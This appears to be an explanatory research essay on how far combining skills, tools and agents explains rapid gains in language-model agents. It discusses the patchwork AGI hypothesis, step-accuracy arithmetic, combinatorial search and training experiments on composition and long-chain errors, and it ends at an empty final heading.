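# Combining skills and tools in language-model agents: how far it explains rapid gains in capability

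## The claim and the arithmetic behind it

A language model on its own produces text. A language-model agent uses one to work on a task over many steps: the model writes a command, software runs it, and the model reads the result before writing the next command. These agents write software, search the web and analyse data, sometimes for hours without human intervention. Their abilities have grown quickly, and some researchers attribute part of this rapid growth to recombination. An agent that can search, run code, keep notes and check its own work may manage tasks that none of those abilities would cover alone, so a modest change in how these abilities work together could produce a large jump in what the agent can do.

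Combining skills and tools is one explanation for the rapid gains in agents' capability. A simpler one is that the models got better. An agent's score can rise because the model improves, because the parts around it improve, or because of how the parts combine. Usually more than one of these contributes, and separating their effects requires a few definitions and a little arithmetic.

### The parts of an agent

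The *model* is the trained network itself. Its weights, the numbers that training produced, stay fixed while the agent runs. The *harness* is the software around the model: the prompts, the tools, the memory and the loop that runs them. (Some authors call it a scaffold.)

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a program that prints dates in the wrong format. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available commands. The model replies with a command, such as a search of the code for the word "date". The harness runs the search and adds the output to the text that the model will read next. The model then writes an edit, which the harness saves, and issues a command to run the program's tests. The harness runs them and returns one failure message, which the model reads before revising the edit. The cycle repeats until the model writes that the job is finished or the harness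 reaches a limit on steps or money. The model itself does not change during this process, only the text it reads.

Each command on the list is a *tool*, a single function such as a web search or a code interpreter. A *skill* is a larger, reusable procedure for a class of tasks, stored as code or as written instructions. The survey *SoK* (2026) defines tools as "atomic primitives with fixed interfaces" and distinguishes skills from plans, which are made for one occasion, and from stored memories, which an agent cannot execute. In the example, the code search is a tool. A skill would be a page of instructions for setting up a safe copy of a program, running its tests and interpreting the failures. It uses several tools and can be reused for the next bug. A *skill library* is the collection of skills an agent can choose from, and *composition* means combining skills or tools so that the output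 of one becomes the input of another. A *checker* is anything that accepts or rejects an answer, such as the test suite in the example.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind make the most far-reaching version of the recombination claim in *Distributional AGI Safety*. Most safety research assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually pictured as a system able to perform any task that humans routinely perform, will arrive as a single model from a single developer. Tomašev and colleagues argue that general capability may instead appear first in a network of agents that each fall well short of it, because the agents' skills and tools fill one another's gaps. They call this a patchwork AGI.

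The paper's example is a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides up the work. Agent B, which has a search tool, finds market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in parsing documents, extracts revenue and net income from those filings. Agent D, which can execute code, runs a trend analysis on the figures. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. Together the agents can do financial analysis, which none of them can do alone, according to the paper.

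Several observations about present systems support the hypothesis. Models have uneven abilities, so one may reason at doctoral level on a hard problem and then blunder on an easy one. Harnesses add to the unevenness because developers usually tune them for one domain, which makes them somewhat worse in others. Buyers have a reason to keep using cheap specialists, because for most tasks a top model's extra quality isn't worth its higher price. Agents also increasingly communicate through shared standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, which let one agent find and use another's skills. Tomašev and colleagues think these standards may matter as much as improvements in the skills themselves.

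They suggest that skills may accumulate in the network slowly, or that the change may come fast, when someone introduces an orchestrator that is better at dividing up tasks and picking the right tool for each piece. They also allow that a central orchestrator may be unnecessary if agents can borrow or buy skills from each other directly. They credit the general idea to Eric Drexler's 2019 Comprehensive AI Services model, in which very high capability comes from many bounded services working together. They mostly add a concern about safety, because a patchwork AGI might not arrive at any clear moment. As a sign of it, they would look for a network that routinely solves problems no member can solve alone, over a wide enough range of subjects.

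The financial report is a weaker example than it looks, because agents B, C and D differ mainly in their tools: a search engine, a parser and a code interpreter. One agent with all three tools might well write the report by itself, in which case the gain came from the tools and the group added little beyond a division of labour. A group could still do better for other reasons, some of which Tomašev and colleagues name, such as the limit on how much text one model can process at once. But the example does not separate their effects from the effect of having the tools.

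In *From AGI to ASI*, a later Google DeepMind paper, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) extend the hypothesis to groups of human-level agents, whose joint abilities might be "far superior to the mere sum of their parts". But they also describe emergence in multi-agent systems as poorly understood. In today's groups, they write, specialisation is often superficial, with the same generalist model given different prompts, and the efficiency gains often come from working in parallel. Parallel copies finish sooner and make more attempts, which is useful but different from having complementary skills.

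### Competence and coordination

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) present an economic model of how much a group gains from complementary skills and how much it loses in working together. They separate *competence*, how good the members are at the tasks, from *coordination*, which governs how output changes as the group grows.

Their example of competence has two kinds of worker. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. The job needs both skills, so the model's rating for a worker or a team is the harmonic mean of the two scores, an average that a single low score pulls down. Either worker alone gets 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both skills, so its rating is 5. The rating nearly triples even though no worker has learned anything. They call this mosaic intelligence, and it is a simple case of the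 recombination claim.

Larger teams can divide work more finely, but each member must also keep up with more colleagues, and details get lost when work changes hands. In the example economy, output per worker peaks at a team size of 1.75/(1 − c) − 1, where c is the coordination score. The best team has six members at c = 0.75, about sixteen at 0.90, and 174 at 0.99. Above 1, a bigger team always produces more per member. The authors admit that the formula is somewhat ad hoc, but they rely on its general shape, in which a small gain in coordination near the threshold of 1 greatly changes the best size.

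The measurements Imas and colleagues collect suggest that AI agents are not yet close to that threshold, even though copies of one model share the same weights, can hand over their complete working state and have no careers to look after. Groups of agents failed on 41 to 87% of tasks across a set of benchmark workflows, because agents worked at cross purposes, lost context in handovers or verified each other's work badly. Adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning by 39 to 70%. In loosely organised groups, early errors grew by a factor of up to 17.2. Where more agents did help, output rose with team size to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten agents produced three to five times as much as one. Imas and colleagues point out that this estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner. They also cite the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who in September 2026 attributed less than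 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination among agents and the rest to single agents working for longer.

Imas and colleagues conclude that an economy near its tipping point could reorganise after an improvement in coordination too small to show up on any benchmark. This is the closest the literature comes to a mechanism for the sudden route in the patchwork hypothesis. But the result comes from a model, and Imas and colleagues say that their scenarios are not forecasts. An exponent of 0.48 to 0.68 is also well below 1. For now, the evidence for large gains from composition has to come mostly from single agents with several tools, where the arithmetic is simpler.

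### Chains of steps

An agent's *step accuracy*, p, is the probability that it gets one step of a task right. If a task has n independent steps and the agent must get all of them right, it finishes the task with probability pⁿ. For fifty steps, this probability is 0.5% at p = 0.90, 36% at 0.98 and 61% at 0.99, so a small gain in step accuracy can greatly increase the chance of finishing a long task.

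The same formula can run backwards, to give the length of task that an agent can handle. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define the *horizon length* as the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free run falls to some chosen rate s. Setting pᴴ = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With s at 50%, a step accuracy of 0.99 gives a horizon of 69 steps, and 0.999 gives 693.

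| Step accuracy | Success on a 50-step task | Horizon length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | about 7 steps |
| 0.98 | 36% | about 34 steps |
| 0.99 | 61% | 69 steps |
| 0.995 | 78% | about 138 steps |
| 0.999 | 95% | 693 steps |

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is approximately −(1 − p), so the horizon at 50% success is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon. (The best team size in *Organizing Intelligence* is also a constant divided by the distance from 1, so it rises steeply for the same reason.) Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that short tests understate progress. A model that goes from 99% to 99.5% on single questions appears to have stalled, but it can now carry out tasks twice as long.

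The horizon also depends heavily on how reliable the agent has to be. At a step accuracy of 0.99, the agent has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, an 80% chance of completing about 22, and a 90% chance of completing about 10.

Whether this supports the claim that capability can leap when no part improves much depends on how improvement is measured. Raising the success rate per step from 0.90 to 0.99 adds nine points on a test of single steps, while on a test of fifty-step tasks it turns near-total failure into success in most cases. But it also cuts errors per step by a factor of ten, which is a large improvement. The formula converts success on single steps into success on whole tasks. It doesn't show how hard it was to remove nine out of ten errors, or whether removing nine out of ten of those that remain will be harder.

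Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the arithmetic also assumes that step accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. Their own experiments contradict the assumption of constant accuracy, since accuracy fell as the runs went on. Errors can also build up within the skills being combined. In *SkillCraft* (2026), a benchmark of 126 tasks on which agents save and reuse sequences of tool calls, skills made from other skills were less reliable because errors accumulated through the nested steps.

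### Retries

Real agents do recover from mistakes, and a harness can help them do so routinely. If a perfect checker inspects each step and the agent may retry once after a failure, the step fails only when both attempts fail. At p = 0.90, that happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Step accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.99, and success on the fifty-step task rises from 0.5% to 61%, without any change to the model. Allowing k attempts at a step raises its accuracy to 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so three attempts would raise step accuracy to 0.999 and success on the whole task to 95%.

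Retrying adds few steps. One attempt in ten needs repeating, so an agent that completes all fifty steps makes about 55 attempts on average. An agent that can check only the finished product succeeds on 0.5% of full runs, so it needs about 180 runs, or 9,000 steps, to reach a 61% chance of at least one success. The model and the checker's quality are the same in both cases. The first agent needs fewer steps because it checks each one as it goes and catches an error before later steps depend on it.

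This is the best arithmetical argument for taking harnesses seriously, and it generously assumes that the checker never errs and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. But a model that misunderstands a step will often misunderstand it again, and many tasks have no checker that can judge a single step.

### Interaction gain

A chain also shows how improving two parts together can add more than the sum of improving each alone. If a task has two steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success, the pair succeeds 25% of the time. Raising either step to 0.9 increases that to 45%, a gain of 20 points. Adding the two gains to the original 25% gives 65%, but raising both steps gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The extra 16 points are the *interaction gain*, the part of an improvement that appears only when parts work together. For two steps in a chain, it always equals the product of the two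 improvements, here 0.4 × 0.4.

In long chains, the interaction gain accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Suppose each step in the fifty-step task has a 90% chance of success. Raising one step to 99% increases the success rate of the whole task from 0.52% to 0.57%. No experiment would detect that change, so a developer who tried the improvements one at a time would have discarded them all. Adding up fifty such gains predicts a success rate of about 3%, but improving all fifty steps together gives 61%.

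Improving two parts together can also yield less than the sum of their separate gains. Suppose either of two tools can do the job, and each works half the time, independently of the other. At least one then works 75% of the time. Raising one tool's success rate to 90% brings the total to 95%, a gain of 20 points. Raising both brings it to 99%, whereas adding the two separate gains would give an impossible 115%. The interaction is minus 16 points because the tools are substitutes, so once one works, the other can add little. Combining good parts therefore doesn't always produce a surplus. It does when each part removes an obstacle that would have kept the others from helping.

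This affects how to interpret experiments such as *ablations*, which remove one part of a system to see what it contributed. Removing either improvement from the improved two-step task lowers success from 81% to 45%, a loss of 36 points. The two contributions therefore seem to add up to 72 points, although the total improvement was only 56. If each improvement is instead added alone to the unimproved task, they seem to add up to 40. Neither procedure is wrong, but the ablations count the interaction gain twice and the additions leave it out. To measure that gain, an experimenter has to run all four versions: neither improvement, each one alone, and both.

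The surplus on the two-step task also depends on the scale. It appears in percentage points but not in ratios, because each improvement multiplies success by 1.8 whether or not the other is present. An interaction gain of this kind can be large and useful, but multiplication is enough to explain it.

### Why counting combinations proves little

A library of 100 skills allows 100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200 ordered sequences of three different skills. Doubling the library to 200 skills raises the number to about 7.9 million. If capability grew in proportion to that number, each new skill would add more capability than the one before, and progress would accelerate sharply.

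Most of those sequences are useless. Economists faced the same problem when they began treating inventions as combinations of older ideas. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) recounts George Akerlof's reply to an early version of the argument, which was that the number of combinations is huge, but aren't most of them like chicken ice cream? The useful ones also take time to find. An agent that tested one sequence a minute, nonstop, would need almost two years to test every sequence from the smaller library and fifteen years for the larger one.

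Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built a theory of economic growth around this difficulty. In his theory, new ideas come from crossing old ones, as plant breeders cross varieties, and every success can be crossed again. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example that starts with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs are any good, they give 49 new ideas. The 149 ideas now make 6,076 untried pairs, which yield 61 more. Growth looks unremarkable for several rounds and then speeds up sharply, and by the sixth round there are 153 million untried pairs. If each trial costs a million dollars, the entire US economy of 2020 could have paid for 21 million of them. From then on, the pace depends on how many trials people can afford, and the supply of combinations no longer matters. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited by the ability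 to turn potential ideas into usable ones, much more than by the ability to generate them.

Jones asks instead how good the best combination is. In his model, n ingredients make 2ⁿ recipes, since each ingredient is either in or out, and the quality of each recipe is a random draw. The quality of the best recipe depends on how quickly very good recipes become rare. Suppose quality follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so that a fraction e⁻ˣ of recipes are better than x. After K draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K. Setting e⁻ˣ equal to 1/K puts the best near ln(K), and with K = 2ⁿ that is n × ln(2), or about 0.69n. Each new ingredient therefore doubles the number of recipes but improves the best one by only about 0.69. Going from ten ingredients to twenty increases the number of recipes from 1,024 to just over a million, while the expected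 quality of the best rises from about 7.5 to 14.4.

Under a Pareto distribution, which has a heavier tail, excellent recipes are still rare but much less so. The value of the best recipe then grows as a power of the number of recipes, K, and so exponentially in the number of ingredients, n. If the share of recipes better than x falls as 1/x², going from ten ingredients to twenty multiplies the value of the best recipe by about 32. The case for explosive recombination therefore depends on the shape of the tail, which counting recipes can't reveal. Jones gets steady exponential growth from thin tails, but only by letting the number of ingredients grow exponentially.

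As the essay on psychohistory points out, his model also makes search too easy, because it lets people sort through all the recipes without effort and work only on the promising ones. An agent can run only a limited number of trials. If it runs 1,024, picked at random, its expected best is about 7.5 whether the library allows a thousand combinations or a billion, so the additional skills don't help. Running more trials soon stops helping too, because 266 skills have about 10⁸⁰ possible subsets, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Genewein and colleagues argue that, in AI generally, giving brute-force search more computing power fails in nearly every domain that is not a toy, and that progress comes from searching more cleverly.

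For an agent, cleverer search means choosing a good combination of skills before trying any. *Generative Skill Composition for LLM Agents* (2026) treats this choice as a central bottleneck as libraries grow, because the agent has to decide which skills to use, how many, and in what order, all at once. In most agents the model makes this choice, so a better model will find better combinations in an unchanged library. From outside, this looks just like a gain from recombination. In the patchwork hypothesis, a smarter orchestrator might set off a sudden jump in capability, but if it is smarter because it runs on a newer model, much of the jump is due to the model.

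## Training a model to combine operations it already knows

A model's ability to combine skills depends partly on its training. Researchers can isolate this ability by giving a model no tools or harness, teaching it a few operations, and then testing whether it can use several of them on one problem. In these experiments, a skill is an operation the model has learned, not a file or program that an agent can read.

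Such a test shows little if the model has already seen the combinations. Models learn from so much text that a two-step maths problem may closely resemble one in their training data. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inventing new operations.

### Nested functions

They wrote 25 short functions that change a string of letters. Each has a meaningless name, such as func_16, so a model can't guess from the name what the function does or remember it from earlier reading. The level of a problem is the number of functions in it. This one is at Level 3:

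func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek")))

The innermost function, func_2, runs first and removes the vowels, which turns htoek into htk. Then func_14 writes every character twice, giving hhttkk. Finally, func_10 alternates lower and upper case, so the answer is hHtTkK. Each step is easy, but the model has to carry out all three in the right order and apply each function to the previous result.

The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. In the first stage, Yuan and colleagues showed the model the code of one function at a time and asked what the function would do to a given string. They kept the correct answers, deleted the code from the prompts and trained the model to reproduce the answers from the function's name alone. This kind of supervised training on a model's own correct answers is called rejection fine-tuning. The model learned the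 individual functions from about 116,000 examples and never saw their code again.

The second stage used reinforcement learning, without worked solutions. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, a program checked each answer's final string, and training made correct answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely. One version trained on single functions and another on nested pairs. The pairs used only some of the 25 functions, and the test problems nested the rest, so the model had never practised nesting the functions in the test.

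| Second stage of training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Supervised training on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

The version that practised single functions got about 90% of them right. If nesting added no difficulty of its own, the chain formula would put its accuracy at 81% on two functions and 73% on three. It did far worse than that, so it mostly lacked the ability to combine functions. Practice on pairs supplied much of this ability, which extended to problems with more nested functions than any in the training. On four functions, accuracy rose from 1% to 15%.

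Training on pairs also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. On the htoek problem, the model from the first stage alternated the case and stopped, answering hToEk. The version trained on single functions skipped doubling the letters and answered hTk. Across Level 3 problems, both of these versions ignored part of the nesting more than half the time. The version trained on pairs never did, and most of its errors came from misapplying a single function.

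Supervised training on the same pairs did much worse, even though Yuan and colleagues repeated it over several rounds with fresh answers from the improving model. Unlike in reinforcement learning, the model learned only from correct answers. But supervised training can help models combine skills in other settings. In *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) added 500 examples that each needed two skills to 4,000 single-skill examples. The score on WildBench, where another model grades replies to complex requests, rose from −22.75 to 23.91. Their skills are much looser categories, such as logical reasoning or debugging, so the gain could also reflect a general improvement in following instructions.

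### Transfer to a number game

Yuan and colleagues then tested whether practice on nested strings would help with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 95, 14 and 18 can reach a target of 99 with 95 − 14 + 18. Some of their models first learned Countdown's basic operations through supervised training, but none had reinforcement learning on the game.

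On Countdown problems with three numbers, a model that knew only the basics of Countdown scored about 17%. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to 20%, and training that included nested functions raised it to 35%. A model that had practised nested string functions without learning the Countdown basics failed completely.

This is close to the four-way comparison needed to measure an interaction gain. The basics alone gave 17%, nested strings alone gave 0%, and the two together gave 35%. If a model with neither would also score zero, about 18 of the 35 points are interaction gain. Perhaps three of those 18 come from any reinforcement learning on strings, since practice on single functions also helped a little. The effect also fades quickly, and with four numbers the best model scored only about 6%.

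### Which combinations are hard

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown itself to find out which combinations they learn first. They object that earlier work, including the string experiment, treats composition as chaining, in which each function's result is passed to the next. A model that has learned to chain may solve deeper problems just by repeating that step more times, which is a different ability from assembling operations in an unfamiliar arrangement.

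To test this, the researchers removed every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C from the training data, including four-number versions such as A/B + C + D. A model with 1.5 billion parameters still learned to use these patterns. Models trained on puzzles with three and four numbers also solved some longer ones. With 32 attempts at each puzzle, they solved 68 to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41 to 45% of six-number puzzles at least once.

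Accuracy depended heavily on how the operations were arranged, even when the number of operations was fixed. The expression (5 + 3) × (7 − 4) = 24 is balanced, because its halves can be worked out separately. In 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24, the second part contains two of the three operations. A model writes from left to right, so it has to write "8 ÷" before the expression that makes this a good choice. When the smallest model wrote four-number expressions whose main operation was division, it got 88% of balanced ones right, compared with 77% when the longer part came first and 61% when it came last. For a model with seven billion parameters, the figures were 91%, 83% and 80%, so unbalanced arrangements reduced its accuracy less.

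Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that writes formal mathematical proofs. Proofs with most of the work in the second part made up 35% of its supervised training data but 29% of the proofs it wrote after reinforcement learning. This comparison is indirect because they had no copy of the model from just before reinforcement learning. The chain formula treats all sequences of equally reliable steps alike, but the Countdown results suggest that the same three operations can be easy for a model in one arrangement and hard in another.

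### Linked mathematics problems

Reinforcement learning favours better attempts over worse ones, so the model learns nothing from a problem once every attempt succeeds. In one training run on 12,000 maths problems, the share of such problems passed 50% within 50 steps and settled at around 75%. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, made easy problems useful again by linking them. For example, one problem asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The answer is 7. The linked version calls this sum X, replaces a number in a second problem with Y, and adds that Y is 6 less than X. The model then needs the first answer to solve the second problem.

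Training on two-part problems also helped models solve three-part ones. A four-billion-parameter model solved 69% of the three-part problems after this training, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. A 30-billion-parameter model solved 78%, compared with 58%.

If three-part accuracy were the product of independent accuracies on each part, the smaller model's accuracy per part would have had to rise from about 74% to 89% to explain the gain. But its average on six ordinary benchmarks rose by only about three points. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from better handling of the links between parts, which includes getting used to how these problems are worded.

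Two controls suggest that the dependence between the parts matters. With training sets of equal size, models trained on linked problems averaged 30.3% on the six benchmarks, against 28.1% for those trained on the original problems. Putting two problems in one prompt without linking them lowered the average to 24.8%. When Xu and colleagues linked the problems but supplied the first answer, the average was 28.0%, no better than with the originals.

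### Single operations and missing ones

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares practice on single operations with practice on whole tasks that combine them. The problems involve data structures, which are ways of arranging the information a program stores. A single operation might insert 4 into the list [1, 2, 3]. A whole task might then delete the first item and insert another number, and the model is rewarded only for the final list.

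Training models on single operations made them better at those operations but gave little or no reliable improvement on composed tasks, while training on composed tasks improved both. The difference was largest on tasks that split into branches and later merge the results. On these, models trained on single operations performed the operations almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell to near zero on the larger composed tasks. *OMEGA* (2025) had found much the same in mathematics, where models often scored above 69% on each of two skills but failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues think the models failed because their training never rewarded combining the skills.

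He and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound on the chance of failure. If a model gets a fraction ε of single operations wrong, its chance of failing a longer task is at most C × ε. The multiplier C depends on how well the practice problems cover the situations that arise during the task, and it is at least as large as the number of steps. With a 1% error rate and 30 steps, the lowest possible bound is 30%, close to the 26% that the chain formula gives. The bound rises when one operation passes the next an input that was rare in the practice problems. In the string experiment, for example, one function puts brackets around every character, which produces strings quite unlike the random ones used in training. When a task branches, several operations can be ready at once. Practice on single operations never includes this situation, so even perfect accuracy on them doesn't guarantee any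 success on the longer task.

Transfer from composed tasks to single operations is easier to explain. Every composed task begins with a single operation, so a model that usually completes the task must usually get that operation right.

The same asymmetry appeared in a test with tools. A model trained on requests needing one function call did poorly on requests needing several, while training on requests needing several worked for both kinds. This was only a small pilot, but it is the closest of these experiments to what an agent does.

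Practice on composed tasks helps a model do more with the operations it already knows, but it doesn't teach the model operations it lacks. It gave only modest improvements when the new task required something outside the training, such as geometry in several dimensions or turning a story about clinic appointments into a data structure. The limit is even clearer in the string-trained model that had never learned the Countdown basics.

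### Combining text and images

A model may know how to perform two operations and still fail to combine them. Ontalvilla, Ormazabal and Azkune (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities*, tested open models that accept both images and text. In one task, the model had to answer a question written in an image. The researchers either had it answer directly or split the work into two calls to the same model, first to transcribe the image and then to answer the transcribed question.

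Splitting the work across two calls raised average accuracy from 19% to 41% for LLaVA 1.6-Vicuna-13B and from 55% to 74% for Llama 3.2 11B. The models' weights were identical in both conditions, so the gain came from the harness, which used the second call to combine skills that the model had failed to combine by itself. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the strongest model tested, the difference was only 0.4 points. Its developers had trained it on invoices, forms and tables, so its training had already included reasoning about text in images.

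Forcing a model to combine operations helped only when it could do each one separately. Molmo-7B counted objects correctly 59% of the time when asked directly. When it first had to locate the objects and then count the entries in its own list, it was correct only 25% of the time, because it was bad at counting entries.

Training narrowed the gap mainly on the task Llama practiced. After Llama practiced adding up the values of pictured playing cards, its accuracy on that task rose from 11% to 72%, well above the 44% it had reached with two calls. Its accuracy at putting cards in order rose from 45% to 61%, but its accuracy on questions rendered as images changed by less than three percentage points.

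### New skills or existing ones

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning teaches language models anything new. As Yuan and colleagues summarise it, the argument rests largely on *coverage*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. A trained model usually beats the original on the first attempt, but the gap shrinks as both get more attempts. If the original model could already find the answer in a few hundred tries, training has only made an occasional success more common.

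Yuan and colleagues reply that such tests use problems the original model could already solve, which leaves it little to learn. They saw the same shrinking gap on problems with one or two functions. But on problems with five functions, the advantage of the model trained on nested functions grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024 attempts.

A growing gap doesn't establish that the model learned a new skill, though they call it clear evidence of one. Suppose the original model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and the trained model once in 25. With 100 attempts, the trained model has a 98% chance of at least one success and the original a 1% chance. With 100,000 attempts, both are almost certain to succeed. The gap grows and then closes, even though training only made an existing success 400 times more frequent. A test that stops at 1,024 attempts may show only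 the growth.

Another difficulty is that Llama had probably read a lot of code containing nested functions, so it may already have known how to work through them. The first training stage could have hidden this ability, since all its examples stopped after a single function, and stopping too early was a common mistake afterwards. In that case, reinforcement learning partly restored an old ability and connected it to the invented functions.

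Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model from scratch on chains of symbol replacements, which removed uncertainty about what it had already seen in training. Reinforcement learning then enabled it to solve new problems that the earlier version rarely solved, even with far more attempts. Supervised training on correct answers helped at first, but the gains then levelled off. These results favour the view that reinforcement learning can build new procedures, although a test with a limited number of attempts can't fully rule out that the earlier version already had them.

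*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that it notes is in tension with the string experiment. Its model could already do short calculations in a finite number system, but reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought no improvement unless earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains. The two results may be compatible, because reinforcement learning can reward only successes that occur. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model sometimes got right. A model that has never linked two calculations may fail every attempt at three or more, leaving no successes to reward.

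Part of the disagreement is over the word "new". Yuan and colleagues count a strategy as new if it combines existing abilities to solve problems that the model couldn't solve before. A sceptic can describe the same change as better use of existing abilities. Either description fits Park and colleagues' finding in Countdown that the original models could write expressions of the withheld pattern but very rarely used them for the right puzzles.

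For an agent, the difference in reliability matters whatever it is called. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts is useless for most work, while one that succeeds 15% of the time may be useful if a checker can pick out the successes. So combining known operations can produce a real gain in capability, within the limits of those operations. But a gain from training is part of the model's weights, so anyone comparing two generations of agents would count it as an improvement in the model.

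## Errors in long chains: a running sum and a million-step puzzle

A model that can combine a few operations may still fail when it has to repeat them hundreds of times. Under the chain formula, this happens because small, independent errors add up. Two experiments from late 2025 tested this explanation by giving models the full plan, so they only had to carry it out. In the first, a running sum, mistakes made further mistakes more likely. In the second, a puzzle, a harness corrected errors well enough for a small model to make over a million moves in a row without a mistake.

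### A running sum

When models fail at long tasks, researchers often blame bad planning or reasoning. Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure execution alone, meaning how reliably a model carries out steps it already knows, so they put everything else in the prompt. This included a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "alarm" stands for 88 and "coach" for −31, the total after both words is 57.

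In the main test, models had to give each new total without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, the open Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. If it had been 99% accurate at every step, about half of its runs would still have been free of mistakes after 69 turns.

When models only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two numbers, they stayed almost perfect over long runs. When they had to add supplied numbers to a running total, accuracy slowly declined. It fell much faster when they had to look up the numbers and keep the total as well, so combining two easy operations reduced accuracy more than either did alone. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a written counter stayed accurate where the running sum had failed, but it only had to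 go up by one each time.

Larger models kept the running sum accurate for more turns, although the smaller ones had the same information. Sinha and colleagues tried to get the same benefit from a smaller model by sampling several answers on each turn and taking the most common one, but this helped only slightly.

### How past mistakes affect later steps

Accuracy on individual turns could have fallen because the conversation was getting longer or because it now contained the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. They checked only whether the model added the right amount to its previous total, so a wrong total carried over from an earlier turn didn't count as a new error.

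Both explanations were partly right. With an error-free history, smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than at the start, while very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 remained almost perfect. But all the models, including the largest, became less accurate as the researchers planted more errors in the history. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since after many wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely.

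Telling models to check their earlier totals gave mixed results. The checks contained their own mistakes and used up the space available for text. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better, because a running sum needs only the latest total.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer, didn't show the effect. The reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models were as accurate on turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewarded them for correct answers rather than likely text. Another is that the test removed their written reasoning after each turn, so they started each turn afresh. Ordinary models told to think step by step still showed the effect, but their old reasoning stayed in the conversation, so this comparison can't settle which explanation is right.

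Reasoning also let models take many more steps in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave each model a whole list of words and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't handle more than six words. With it, the limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the chain formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. That comparison is loose, because a model can add a list in any order or in groups, whereas in the turn-by-turn test it must add in sequence.

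No one appears to have published a rerun of either test on later models. The 2025 figures are probably out of date, since agents now complete much longer tasks, but it is unclear by how much. Other tests show that past errors can still mislead newer models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested models on spatial puzzles with and without earlier mistakes in the conversation. If the mistakes made no difference, the same puzzles should be easy both times, and the correlation between the two sets of results should be close to 1. It was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

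Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) found, in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, that removing mistakes from the history can also hurt performance. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, mainly on filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, by looking up the right entries with tools. The researchers stopped 319 runs after an agent had entered a wrong value, edited the record of the run, and let one of the two models take over. They then measured how many of the next two or three unfinished or incorrect entries ended up right.

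With the original record, the models got 50% of these entries right. Adding a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised this to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. Accuracy fell to 44% when Pakhomov and colleagues instead rewrote the record to show that the agent had entered the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one. The two edits differed in more than one way, including who appeared to have written the correct value, so the experiment doesn't show exactly why one helped and the other hurt.

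In the running sum, an old mistake existed only in the conversation, so deleting it removed the problem. An agent's mistakes can also remain in files and databases. During *compaction*, the harness replaces a long history with a summary so that the agent can continue. A summary that leaves out a mistake may improve the model's next few answers but also hide damage that the agent still needs to repair.

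### A million moves without an error

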